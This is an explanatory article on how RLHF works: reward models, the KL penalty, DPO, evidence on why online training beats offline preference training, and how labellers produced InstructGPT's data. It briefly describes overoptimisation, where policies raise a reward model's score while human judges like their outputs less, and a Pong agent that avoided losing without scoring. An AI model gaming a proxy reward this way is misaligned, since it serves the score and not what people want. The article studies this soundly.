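# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback works, and how good its human feedback is

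## What is RLHF, and what does it ask of the people who label?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Usually, people compare two or more of a language model's answers to the same request and choose the best one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on these choices so that it can give any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a faithful summary or a helpful reply. It became widely known in late 2022 through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it.

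Two questions about RLHF remain open. The first is why it works as well as it does. Simpler procedures train the language model directly on the same human choices between answers and in theory aim at the same result, yet developers keep returning to RLHF, which is more demanding to run. The second is what those choices measure. Someone who picks one answer over another may be responding to its accuracy, its length or the instructions on the screen, and the training procedure does not distinguish between these reasons.

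### One prompt, two answers

After pretraining, a model only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, explains that a model given a quiz question may well produce more quiz questions, because one usually follows another in its training text. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning. Labellers, the people who write and judge answers for training, write good replies to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to reproduce them. Researchers call the resulting model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

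*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a public collection of judgements on chatbot answers. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Answer A, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a current source. Answer B, from the older model Flan-T5-XXL, is just "Jacob Zuma". The user prefers A.

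Supervised fine-tuning on this prompt would need a labeller to write a reply, perhaps one sentence naming Ramaphosa. That is easy here, but politeness or harmlessness rarely comes down to one correct wording, and Liu and colleagues argue that people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one. So in the second stage labellers only compare replies. Each comparison yields a preference label, which here records only that A beat B. A is correct and B is wrong, but A is also longer and more cautious, and only the pattern across thousands of other labels can show which of these differences mattered.

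### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers A to B, for a prompt $x$, as

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, likened this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. The reward model itself is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Developers adjust it to make the following loss small on average, where $y_w$ is the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ the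 one that lost:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A. Let $d$ be the score of A minus the score of B. The average loss is $-0.73\log\sigma(d) - 0.27\log\sigma(-d)$, which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.73$. That gives $d = \log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1.0. Only the difference matters, since scores of 1 and 0 fit the labels as well as 101 and 100. The estimate also depends on what we assume about mistakes. Christiano's team assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they slip even when one option is plainly better. Under that assumption, the same 73% implies a difference of 1.13.

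Two different crowds of 100 people can produce the same labels. In one, everyone is undecided and would choose A on 73% of occasions. In the other, 73 people are certain of A and 27 are certain of B. The fitted gap is 1.0 for both. Comparing labellers with one another doesn't distinguish the crowds either, because two people picked at random agree about 61% of the time in both ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$). Asking each person twice would distinguish them, because about 39% of the undecided crowd would give a different answer the second time, while nobody in the divided crowd would. The Bradley–Terry model most naturally describes the undecided crowd, with one underlying score and some noise around it, but developers apply it to both.

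In practice, nobody collects 100 labels for one pair. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). With one label on a pair, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two scores grows. The scores stay reasonable because the same network has to fit many similar pairs at once, and because developers stop training early. Ouyang's team went through their data only once, because further passes quickly made the reward model worse on comparisons outside the training set.

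### Reward, less a penalty

In the third stage nobody labels anything. The policy generates new answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The classic choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Developers maximise the average score minus a penalty:

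$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes change.

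The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the Zuma answer 80% of the time and the Ramaphosa answer 20%, with no other answers possible. With a score gap of 1 in favor of the Ramaphosa answer and $\beta = 1$, the odds of that answer rise by a factor of 2.7, and its share goes from 20% to about 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and its share goes to almost 100%. The model then almost never gives the Zuma answer, even though 27% of the crowd preferred it. The labels determine which answer becomes more likely, but the size of the change depends on $\beta$, which the developers choose.

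*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps new answers similar to those used to train the reward model. The second reason matters because developers want to raise the quality of the answers themselves, the true reward, and the reward model's score is only a proxy for it, estimated from limited data. When the same team trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties, labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' judgements. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

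### Skipping the reward model

The simple form of the best policy also suggests a shortcut. If the scores determine the best policy, then a policy implies a set of scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round to express the score of an answer through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

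The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the terms for each policy grouped together, gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

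Each training step raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, more strongly where the policy's implied scores put the pair in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In the South African example with $\beta = 1$, it arrives at exactly the policy worked out above, raising A's share from 20% to 40%. Rafailov's team also proved that, under mild assumptions, rewriting the score in this way still allows every pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can express. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

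DPO is offline preference training, meaning it uses a fixed set of labelled pairs. The third stage of RLHF is online, because the policy keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score. This difference doesn't matter when only two answers are possible, but a real policy can produce an enormous number of answers that no labeller has compared.

In the older papers, "online" can also describe how labels are collected. Christiano's team kept asking people for fresh comparisons as its game-playing programs changed. When the team used only comparisons from the start of training, the programs could behave bizarrely. In the table-tennis game Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. Stiennon's team collected labels in large batches and retrained between them. They called this offline, although their reinforcement learning was online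 in the sense above.

On-policy answers are sampled from the policy being trained. Lambert (2026), a researcher who has trained many such models, notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people who collect preference labels use the term more loosely, for answers from the current family of models. The PRISM pair would not be on-policy in either sense if a developer used it to train a new model today.

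### From video clips to chatbots

The modern form of the method dates from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Labellers watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games. They chose the better clip, called a tie or declared the two impossible to compare, typically within three to five seconds. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no scoring rule. Most of the other tasks were standard benchmarks with scoring rules, which the researchers hid from the learning program and used afterwards to check the result. On the simulated robotics benchmarks, training with 700 human comparisons produced scores close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Conversations have no such scoring rule, so later work on language models has mostly had to check human judgements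 against other human judgements.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred summaries from the team's smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times the size that had learned only by imitation was preferred to the human-written summaries 43% of the time. In an earlier project, labellers had rewarded summaries that the researchers considered poor, so Stiennon's team gave labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and kept checking that labellers agreed with them. The labels became more consistent, but the standard they followed was the researchers' idea of a good summary. That standard was defensible for summaries, but the same practice carried over to much less clear-cut requests.

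Ouyang and colleagues took that step in 2022 with InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, screened partly for agreement with the researchers. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers. The team used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

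### What the labeller did

An InstructGPT labeller saw a customer's request beside one of the model's outputs. The labeller rated the output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, was inappropriate for a customer assistant, contained violence or gave harmful advice. After doing this for every output, the labeller ranked the outputs from best to worst and was encouraged to mark ties where two seemed equally good. The screen showed the total time spent.

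Labelers sorted between four and nine outputs at a time. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairs and is much quicker than making 36 separate comparisons. The team dropped the ties and used only the remaining pairs in the reward model's loss, not the ratings or the yes-or-no answers.

The instructions listed three criteria for outputs, helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and explained what to do when they conflicted. For the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first, but a much more helpful output could be ranked higher if it was only slightly less truthful and the stakes were low. In borderline cases, labellers were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. For the training labels, however, the team had put helpfulness to the user first. In a hard case, the same careful labeller might therefore have ranked two outputs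 one way for training and the opposite way for evaluation.

Labellers also had to guess what the customer wanted, usually from the prompt alone. They could skip requests that were too unclear, and generally had to skip those beyond their expertise. Ouyang's team acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group of paid contractors, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from customers whom OpenAI had at first drawn from its own networks. The contractors agreed on about three-quarters of comparisons.

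*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the known problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the training of the policy. It also separates problems that better practice could fix, such as careless mistakes by labellers, from those that no form of RLHF could fully overcome, such as tasks too hard for people to judge even with unlimited time. Its formal account of RLHF assumes a single human whose wishes fit a single reward function, which Casper and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. That account leaves out cases like the divided crowd, in which 73 people are certain of A and 27 are certain of B.

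### Where human labels remain

Developers now use other training signals alongside preference labels. When a program can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no preference judgments. Lambert describes this as the fastest-moving part of training after pretraining, and RLHF as the main tool for style, tone and other qualities that are hard to check. Developers often use both on the same model, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek finished training its reasoning model R1, released in 2025, with a stage that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

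AI systems have also taken over part of the judging. Lambert reports that text from stronger models has largely replaced human writing for the example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Academic studies find that AI-generated preference labels do about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know how much of each kind they use. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and notes how little they disclose about it.

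Human labels are expensive, which is some evidence that companies find them worth having. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries as small, and expects developers to throw out much of the early data. Some products also collect judgements from their users by showing two answers side by side or offering a thumbs-up button, though companies may use these to compare models rather than train them. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

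## Why does training through a reward model beat training on the preferences directly?

A developer who already has preference labels could run DPO on them directly. Training a reward model first takes more computation and adds a second network that can go wrong, with no apparent benefit.

The advantage is hard to explain because, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) points out, a reward model can't hold more information about the labellers' preferences than the labels do. Developers train the reward model on those labels, starting from the same pretrained network as the policy. By the data processing inequality, no computation on a set of data can add information about where the data came from. The new answers that the policy produces during online training add no information about the preferences either, since no person judges them.

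Yet online training usually works better than purely offline training. Swamy and colleagues cite comparisons by university researchers, an industry team and open-source developers that all favour it. Rafailov's team had found DPO as good as PPO or better, but *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that later analyses found PPO did better. Researchers then ran DPO in repeated rounds, collecting new pairs from the updated model each time, and got much stronger results than from a single offline pass.

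### When both routes reach the same policy

Under idealised conditions the detour makes no difference at all, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* contains a proof. The idea, familiar from DPO, is to treat a policy as a reward model. With the reference policy left out for now, an answer's score is just the logarithm of its probability:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Offline training then searches the available policies for the one, $\hat\pi$, whose scores make the labels most likely under the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting a reward model means searching for the scores that make the labels most likely. If the available reward models are exactly the scores that some available policy defines, both searches compare the same candidates by the same criterion, so both end at $\log \hat\pi$.

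Reinforcement learning then has to turn these scores back into a policy. In the simplest version of the theorem, a bonus for varied answers (the policy's entropy) takes the place of the KL penalty. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e$ raised to its score:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\log \hat\pi(y' \mid x)}} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

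The denominator is 1 because the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. The extra work gives the developer the same policy that offline training had already found.

The proof assumes that reward models and policies can represent the same functions and that both procedures find the true optimum. A second version restores the KL penalty and shows that RLHF and DPO give the same result. It also assumes that the network can represent the best policies an unrestricted search would find. In practice, reward models and policies seem able to represent nearly the same functions, since their networks usually differ only in the last layer.

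Neither version requires the labels to cover the possible answers well. But when the labels leave several policies tied for best, the theorem shows only that both routes have the same set of tied policies, not which of them a training run will reach.

### A comparison with almost everything held equal

To see where the theory fails, Swamy's team ran both kinds of training on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon's project, using Pythia, a family of small open models made for research. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned model, used the same human labels and minimised the same DPO loss with the same settings. Offline training used the human-labelled pairs directly. For online training, the team fitted a reward model to those pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and ranked them by the reward model's score. They then used the top and bottom summaries as a new pair for DPO.

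This is a mild form of online training, because the researchers drew the samples in one batch instead of continuously. GPT-4o then judged the finished models' summaries against human-written ones. The figures in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* are averages over three runs with different random seeds:

| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
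| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same starting point and number of training steps, online training scored about 6 percentage points higher than offline training at both model sizes. The last row is more surprising. After offline DPO had already used the labels, online training with a reward model fitted to those same labels improved the smaller policy by almost 10 points, while a second offline pass added only 2.5. Online training also did better on the training objective, which involves no AI judge, so its advantage can't come only from producing text that GPT-4o happens to prefer.

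### Fresh samples, easier optimisation and wider data

The most direct explanation is that feedback on a policy's own current answers is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues attribute this view to Tang and colleagues (2024) and object that nobody has given a mechanism for it. The feedback comes from the reward model, whose information about the task all comes from the old labels and the pretrained network. In principle, one could calculate the best policy from the reward model without drawing any samples, though no developer has the computing power to do so. The objection shows that fresh samples add no information about what people prefer, but they could still make the existing information easier to use.

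Xu and colleagues (2024) had proposed a similar explanation, that offline training faces a harder optimisation problem and gets stuck in poor solutions. They compared DPO with PPO, which use different losses. Both of Swamy's arms used the same loss, so a difference in losses cannot explain the gap in the table. A subtler version of the idea compares extra samples to extra digits in a Sudoku. The starting digits already determine the solution, but filling in a few more makes it faster to find.

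To test this, the researchers added the prompts from the fine-tuning data to the online arm, nearly tripling its number of prompts. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. With 600 test prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by about 2 points, so these gains are indistinguishable from zero. This result is evidence against the Sudoku idea, although the original batch of samples may already have provided most of the benefit of redundant examples.

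Online training also improved on offline DPO when the data was less varied. The human labels in this experiment compare summaries from many different models, and a reward model might learn more from such a mixture than a policy can. If that explains the gap, narrower data should shrink it. Swamy's team therefore sampled new pairs from the fine-tuned model alone and had GPT-4o label them. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 56.8%, and a round of online training on top of it raised this to 65.2%.

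They take this as evidence against the explanation, but the other result from the same experiment suggests otherwise. When both arms started from the fine-tuned model, online training reached 58.8%, 2 points above offline training. The gap was 6.4 points when people had labelled other models' summaries. They find the smaller gap unsurprising, because both arms now learn from the same model's samples, one with GPT-4o's labels and the other with labels from a reward model trained to imitate them. The gap would also shrink if much of it usually came from the offline arm having to learn from other models' answers. The jump to 65.2% includes an additional round of training, and they report no second offline round with these labels for comparison.

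### Answers that nobody compared

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise reason why it matters whose answers the labels cover. To illustrate it, we can add a third answer to the South African example from the previous section. Suppose the policy names Ramaphosa 15% of the time, Zuma 60% and Thabo Mbeki 25%. Labellers have compared only the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers, and their labels imply a score gap of 1. As before, $\beta = 1$.

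The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two labelled answers. It is smallest when the policy is about 0.68 times as likely to answer Ramaphosa as Zuma. A policy that answers Ramaphosa 32% of the time, Zuma 48% and Mbeki 20% achieves this. So does a policy that answers Mbeki 99% of the time and splits the other 1% between Ramaphosa and Zuma in that ratio. Both policies have the same loss, so the labels provide no basis for choosing the first, which is the sensible one.

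In RLHF, the policy generates the Mbeki answer during training and the reward model scores it. If the reward model scores Mbeki the same as Zuma, the best policy is the one with shares of 32%, 48% and 20%. The KL penalty also applies to every answer the policy gives, labelled or not. The penalty is about 0.1 for the sensible policy and about 1.3 for the one that nearly always names Mbeki, more than the score gap between the labelled answers.

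Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO need labels that cover everything the policy might come to produce (global coverage), while online RLHF needs only labels that cover answers near the policy's starting point (local coverage). They also propose a hybrid called HyPO, which trains on the labelled pairs as DPO does but also samples from the policy to measure and penalise its drift from that starting point.

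Swamy, who worked on both papers, and his later co-authors accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Adding a sampled KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Some offline methods work well without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and online methods also outperform offline ones on tasks where staying close to the starting model hardly matters.

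*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* adds that both arms of the main experiment used the same form of penalty. This point is weaker than it looks, because the same DPO loss was applied to other models' summaries in the offline arm and to the policy's own summaries in the online arm. The comparison therefore changed coverage along with all the other differences between old and new pairs.

### Judging as the easier thing to learn

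Another explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies do. According to Swamy's team, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) argued that online training has the advantage when the best answers lie outside the range of the labelled ones. A reward model that still scores those answers sensibly can guide the policy towards them.

The experiments support the premise. Swamy's team fitted the same network to the same labels twice, once as an ordinary reward model that gives the whole answer a single score, and once as a DPO policy whose probabilities define the scores. They measured the likelihood each gave to human choices it had not seen, where 0.5 is chance. At 1.4 billion parameters, the ordinary reward model reached 0.593 and the DPO policy 0.526. At 2.8 billion, they reached 0.610 and 0.545. A policy trained without the reference term scored in between. The ordinary reward model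 was also the best of the three at picking one summary out of 25 samples.

As the researchers acknowledge, this leaves open why the same network should learn less from the same labels when its scores take the form of a policy. They explain this with an old idea from computer science, that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. They call the difference a generation–verification gap.

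Suppose, for example, that a maze has 20 junctions with two possible directions at each. A policy lists which way to turn at every junction, so there are about a million possible policies ($2^{20}$). A reward model scores complete routes, and might need only a simple rule, such as preferring routes that reach the exit in fewer steps. Say there are eight plausible rules. Each comparison between two routes has two possible outcomes, so it can at best halve the remaining candidates. Singling out one policy among a million therefore takes at least 20 comparisons, while singling out one of eight rules can take as few as three.

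With the rule and a map of the maze, a computer can work out the best route without any more labels. This narrows the search from a million policies to the eight or fewer that are best under one of the rules. Reinforcement learning does this route-finding. It adds no information about preferences, in line with the data processing inequality, but it turns a rule learned from few labels into a policy that would have taken many more labels to learn directly. If none of the eight rules is right, the computed route leads to the wrong exit.

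Text has the same asymmetry. A reward model reads a finished summary and gives it one number. A policy writes a token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token has to anticipate everything that could follow. In the entropy version of the problem, the best probability of token $a$ after the partial answer $s$ is

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid x, s) \;\propto \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} e^{r(x,y)}$$

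Computing a policy's scores takes only a logarithm, but deriving a policy from scores requires summing over all possible continuations, which reinforcement learning approximates through trial and error.

The maze has far fewer rules than policies, but the equivalence theorem assumes that the two networks can represent equally many functions, so neither has the advantage of fewer candidates to choose from. Swamy and colleagues therefore also rely on the observation that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they have the capacity for complicated ones. This tendency leads a network learning to score answers to a simple reward function. It helps less when a network learns a policy directly, because even a simple reward function may require a complicated policy.

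*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also proves a precise version of this claim. If the reward model is chosen from a restricted set of simple ones, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for it without error, that policy fits the labels best among all policies that are optimal for some reward model in the set. Offline training could in principle search only those policies, but the researchers know of no practical way to restrict it to them without fitting a reward model first.

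### Taking the difference away

The theory assumes that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. To test this, Swamy's team paired policies and reward models of different sizes, sampled up to 25 summaries from the policy, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose about as well as one with 6.9 billion. A large reward model also did no better than a small one at choosing among a small policy's summaries. Making the policy larger did help. So a small network seems to be enough to capture the labelled preferences, at least for this task.

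The more demanding tests use tasks where judging should have no such advantage. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, less than a tenth of the usual length. Choosing so few tokens takes almost no planning, so a policy should be about as easy to learn as a reward model. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs, since no human labels existed. Adding online training after offline DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. On full summaries, the same step had raised the smaller model's win rate from 49.7% to 59.3%.

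In the other test, the researchers made judging harder by ranking summaries with ROUGE-L, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference text that the model never sees. To predict this score well, a reward model would practically have to know each hidden reference, and a policy that knew the references could copy them out. Online training did not improve the average score, which was 0.354 before it and 0.352 after. A second offline pass raised the score to 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

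Both tests could have refuted the hypothesis, and both results match its predictions. But each test also changed something else that could explain its result. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the same number of labelled pairs covers them much better, and the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had little chance of learning the criterion, and a poor reward model would not help a policy under any of the theories. A more decisive test would change how hard the summaries are to write without changing how well the labels cover them.

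If reward models win because they need fewer labels, their advantage should disappear once there are enough labels to learn the policy directly. When the researchers trained on smaller and larger shares of roughly 93,000 labelled comparisons, the gap between the two methods stayed about the same. They conclude that even the full set is far too small to determine a good policy. That may be right, but the gap would also stay the same if it had little to do with the number of labels.

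### When each method should win

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, approach the problem through the assumptions of the equivalence theorem. Their analysis starts with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and asks what happens when one of the networks is too limited to represent the ideal solution:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
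|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the ideal policy** | RLHF and DPO do equally well | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either may win |

When only the policy model is too limited, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy that model can represent. DPO instead finds the policy whose implied rewards best match people's choices, which can be a worse policy. When only the reward model is too limited, DPO avoids the reward model's errors. If both models are too limited but can represent the same functions, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

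Shi and colleagues analyze a version of online DPO in which new pairs get their labels from the true preferences, as if people had judged them. Unlike the version in Swamy's experiment, this one brings in new information. But it cannot make up for a policy that is too limited, and in some cases RLHF still performs better.

The table also suggests a risk in saving money on the reward model. Shi and colleagues give InstructGPT as an example of unequal capacity, since its largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion. If the smaller network could not represent what labellers valued, the theory would favour DPO. Swamy's results with small reward models suggest that Reddit summaries are too simple for this to matter, but the results provide little evidence about tasks where good judgement is itself difficult.

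Shi and colleagues find that RLHF has an advantage over DPO when labels are limited, even if both networks can represent the ideal solution. In the task they construct, an answer has $d$ features, but the true reward depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ labels, DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while the error of a reward model limited to a small number of features is about $k \log d / n$, ignoring smaller factors. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, $d$ is 10,000 and $k \log d$ is about 92, so the reward model needs roughly a hundredth as many labels for the same error.

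Here the simplicity argument is a theorem, so it no longer depends on loose claims about how neural networks behave. However, the task is artificial and built to show the difference, and the reward model is designed to look for a short list of features. DPO cannot use the short list in the same way because expressing the reward through a policy can distort the reward's simple structure.

### Can a policy judge what it cannot produce?

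Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a DPO policy can learn to judge answers without learning to generate good ones. This contradicts part of the account by Swamy's team, who say DPO policies do poorly as reward models because they have to learn something as complex as generating good answers. A policy's score for an answer depends on how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and an answer can become several times likelier while remaining extremely rare. Suppose correct answers start with a total probability of one in a trillion. For the policy to score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of $\beta$, that total need only rise to about 2.7 in a trillion. The policy could then judge perfectly and still almost never produce a correct answer.

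They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point in a network exactly once. These routes are easy to check, but there is no known efficient method for finding them in general. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. As a reward model, the resulting policy picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. When it had to generate routes, none were correct.

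Razin and colleagues argue that these implicit reward models are weaker because they depend on exact wording. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of an answer. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so what the model learns about one carries over to the others. A policy's score instead comes from the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability takes probability from others. Training that makes "Yes" more likely as the first word of a reply can therefore make "Sure" less likely, even though the two mean the same.

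In a small experiment, the team trained both kinds of reward model to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, using four wordings of each. Both then ranked those wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model was still right every time, while the policy was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. With realistic training data and six models of up to 8 billion parameters, the ordinary reward models still did better on paraphrased and translated answers, but by much less. When the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code, the policies judged as well as the ordinary reward models or better.

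This weakens Swamy's explanation of why the two kinds of reward model differ, but not the central claim that good policies take more labels to learn than good reward models. If anything, the Hamiltonian result supports that claim, because it shows that offline training can fit a policy to its preference labels almost perfectly and still leave it unable to produce the answers people prefer. The work on wording also suggests a different reason why online training succeeds. A policy's new answers usually say familiar things in unfamiliar words, and an ordinary reward model has its clearest advantage on such answers. Razin and colleagues measured only how well models rank answers, so it remains untested whether this advantage is large enough to explain the better policies.

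### Beyond Reddit summaries

The Swamy experiments cover one main task, with GPT-4o as the judge and policies of at most 2.8 billion parameters in the training comparison. Later work also finds that online training wins, but mostly under conditions that can't distinguish between the explanations. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* compared training schedules on mathematics problems and on following instructions. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a page of research summaries from the teaching site DAIR.AI, online and semi-online methods clearly beat offline ones on both. The original puzzle doesn't arise for the mathematics problems, because a program can check every new answer, which gives online training information that an offline data set does not contain.

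The same applies to *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to pick the best of several computer programs. It compared DPO with GRPO, an online algorithm that rates several sampled answers to a prompt against one another. GRPO beat DPO by 23.27 points in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 6.65 points in models with 14 billion. A variant of GRPO that uses less compute and takes several training steps on each batch of samples did no better than DPO at the larger size, where DPO needed less than a quarter as much compute. If preference training follows the same pattern, the benefit of online training may be smaller than experiments on small Pythia models suggest.

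*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a related theorem by Setlur and colleagues about imitation, where a policy learns from example answers or actions instead of preferences. The theorem covers experts who solve the same problem in different ways. With $n$ examples, the shortfall from imitating them shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the shortfall from learning to judge solutions shrinks like $1/n$. A hundred times as much data would cut the shortfall from imitation by at most a factor of 10 and the shortfall from judging by a factor of about 100. This fits the idea that learning to judge solutions takes less data than learning to produce them.

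*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) describes another way online training narrows the search. Among the many policies that solve a new task, online reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. The paper does not compare online reinforcement learning with DPO, which has its own built-in pull towards the reference policy. Still, the same training run could favour both policies close to the original model and policies that suit a simple reward model.

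Swamy and colleagues expect the benefit of a reward model to grow on longer tasks, such as extended conversations or work by AI agents, because planning many steps ahead makes a good policy harder to learn. The results in *Aletheia* suggest that the benefit shrinks as models get larger. Today's systems are both much larger than Pythia and used for much longer tasks, so the two effects would work against each other.

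## What does RLHF change in a model?

Online reinforcement learning tends to produce a model close to the one it started from, yet people often prefer the new model by a wide margin. One explanation is that pretraining gave the model most of its knowledge and abilities, and RLHF mainly brings out the parts that people like. The other is that RLHF teaches the model to behave in ways it could not before. If the first explanation is right, a few good examples or a well-written prompt might replace much of the labelling, and no amount of labelling would make up for weak pretraining.

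### A thousand examples

The best-known statement of the first view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and later training only teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. Zhou's team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts paired with good answers, without preference labels or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves, in a uniform style.

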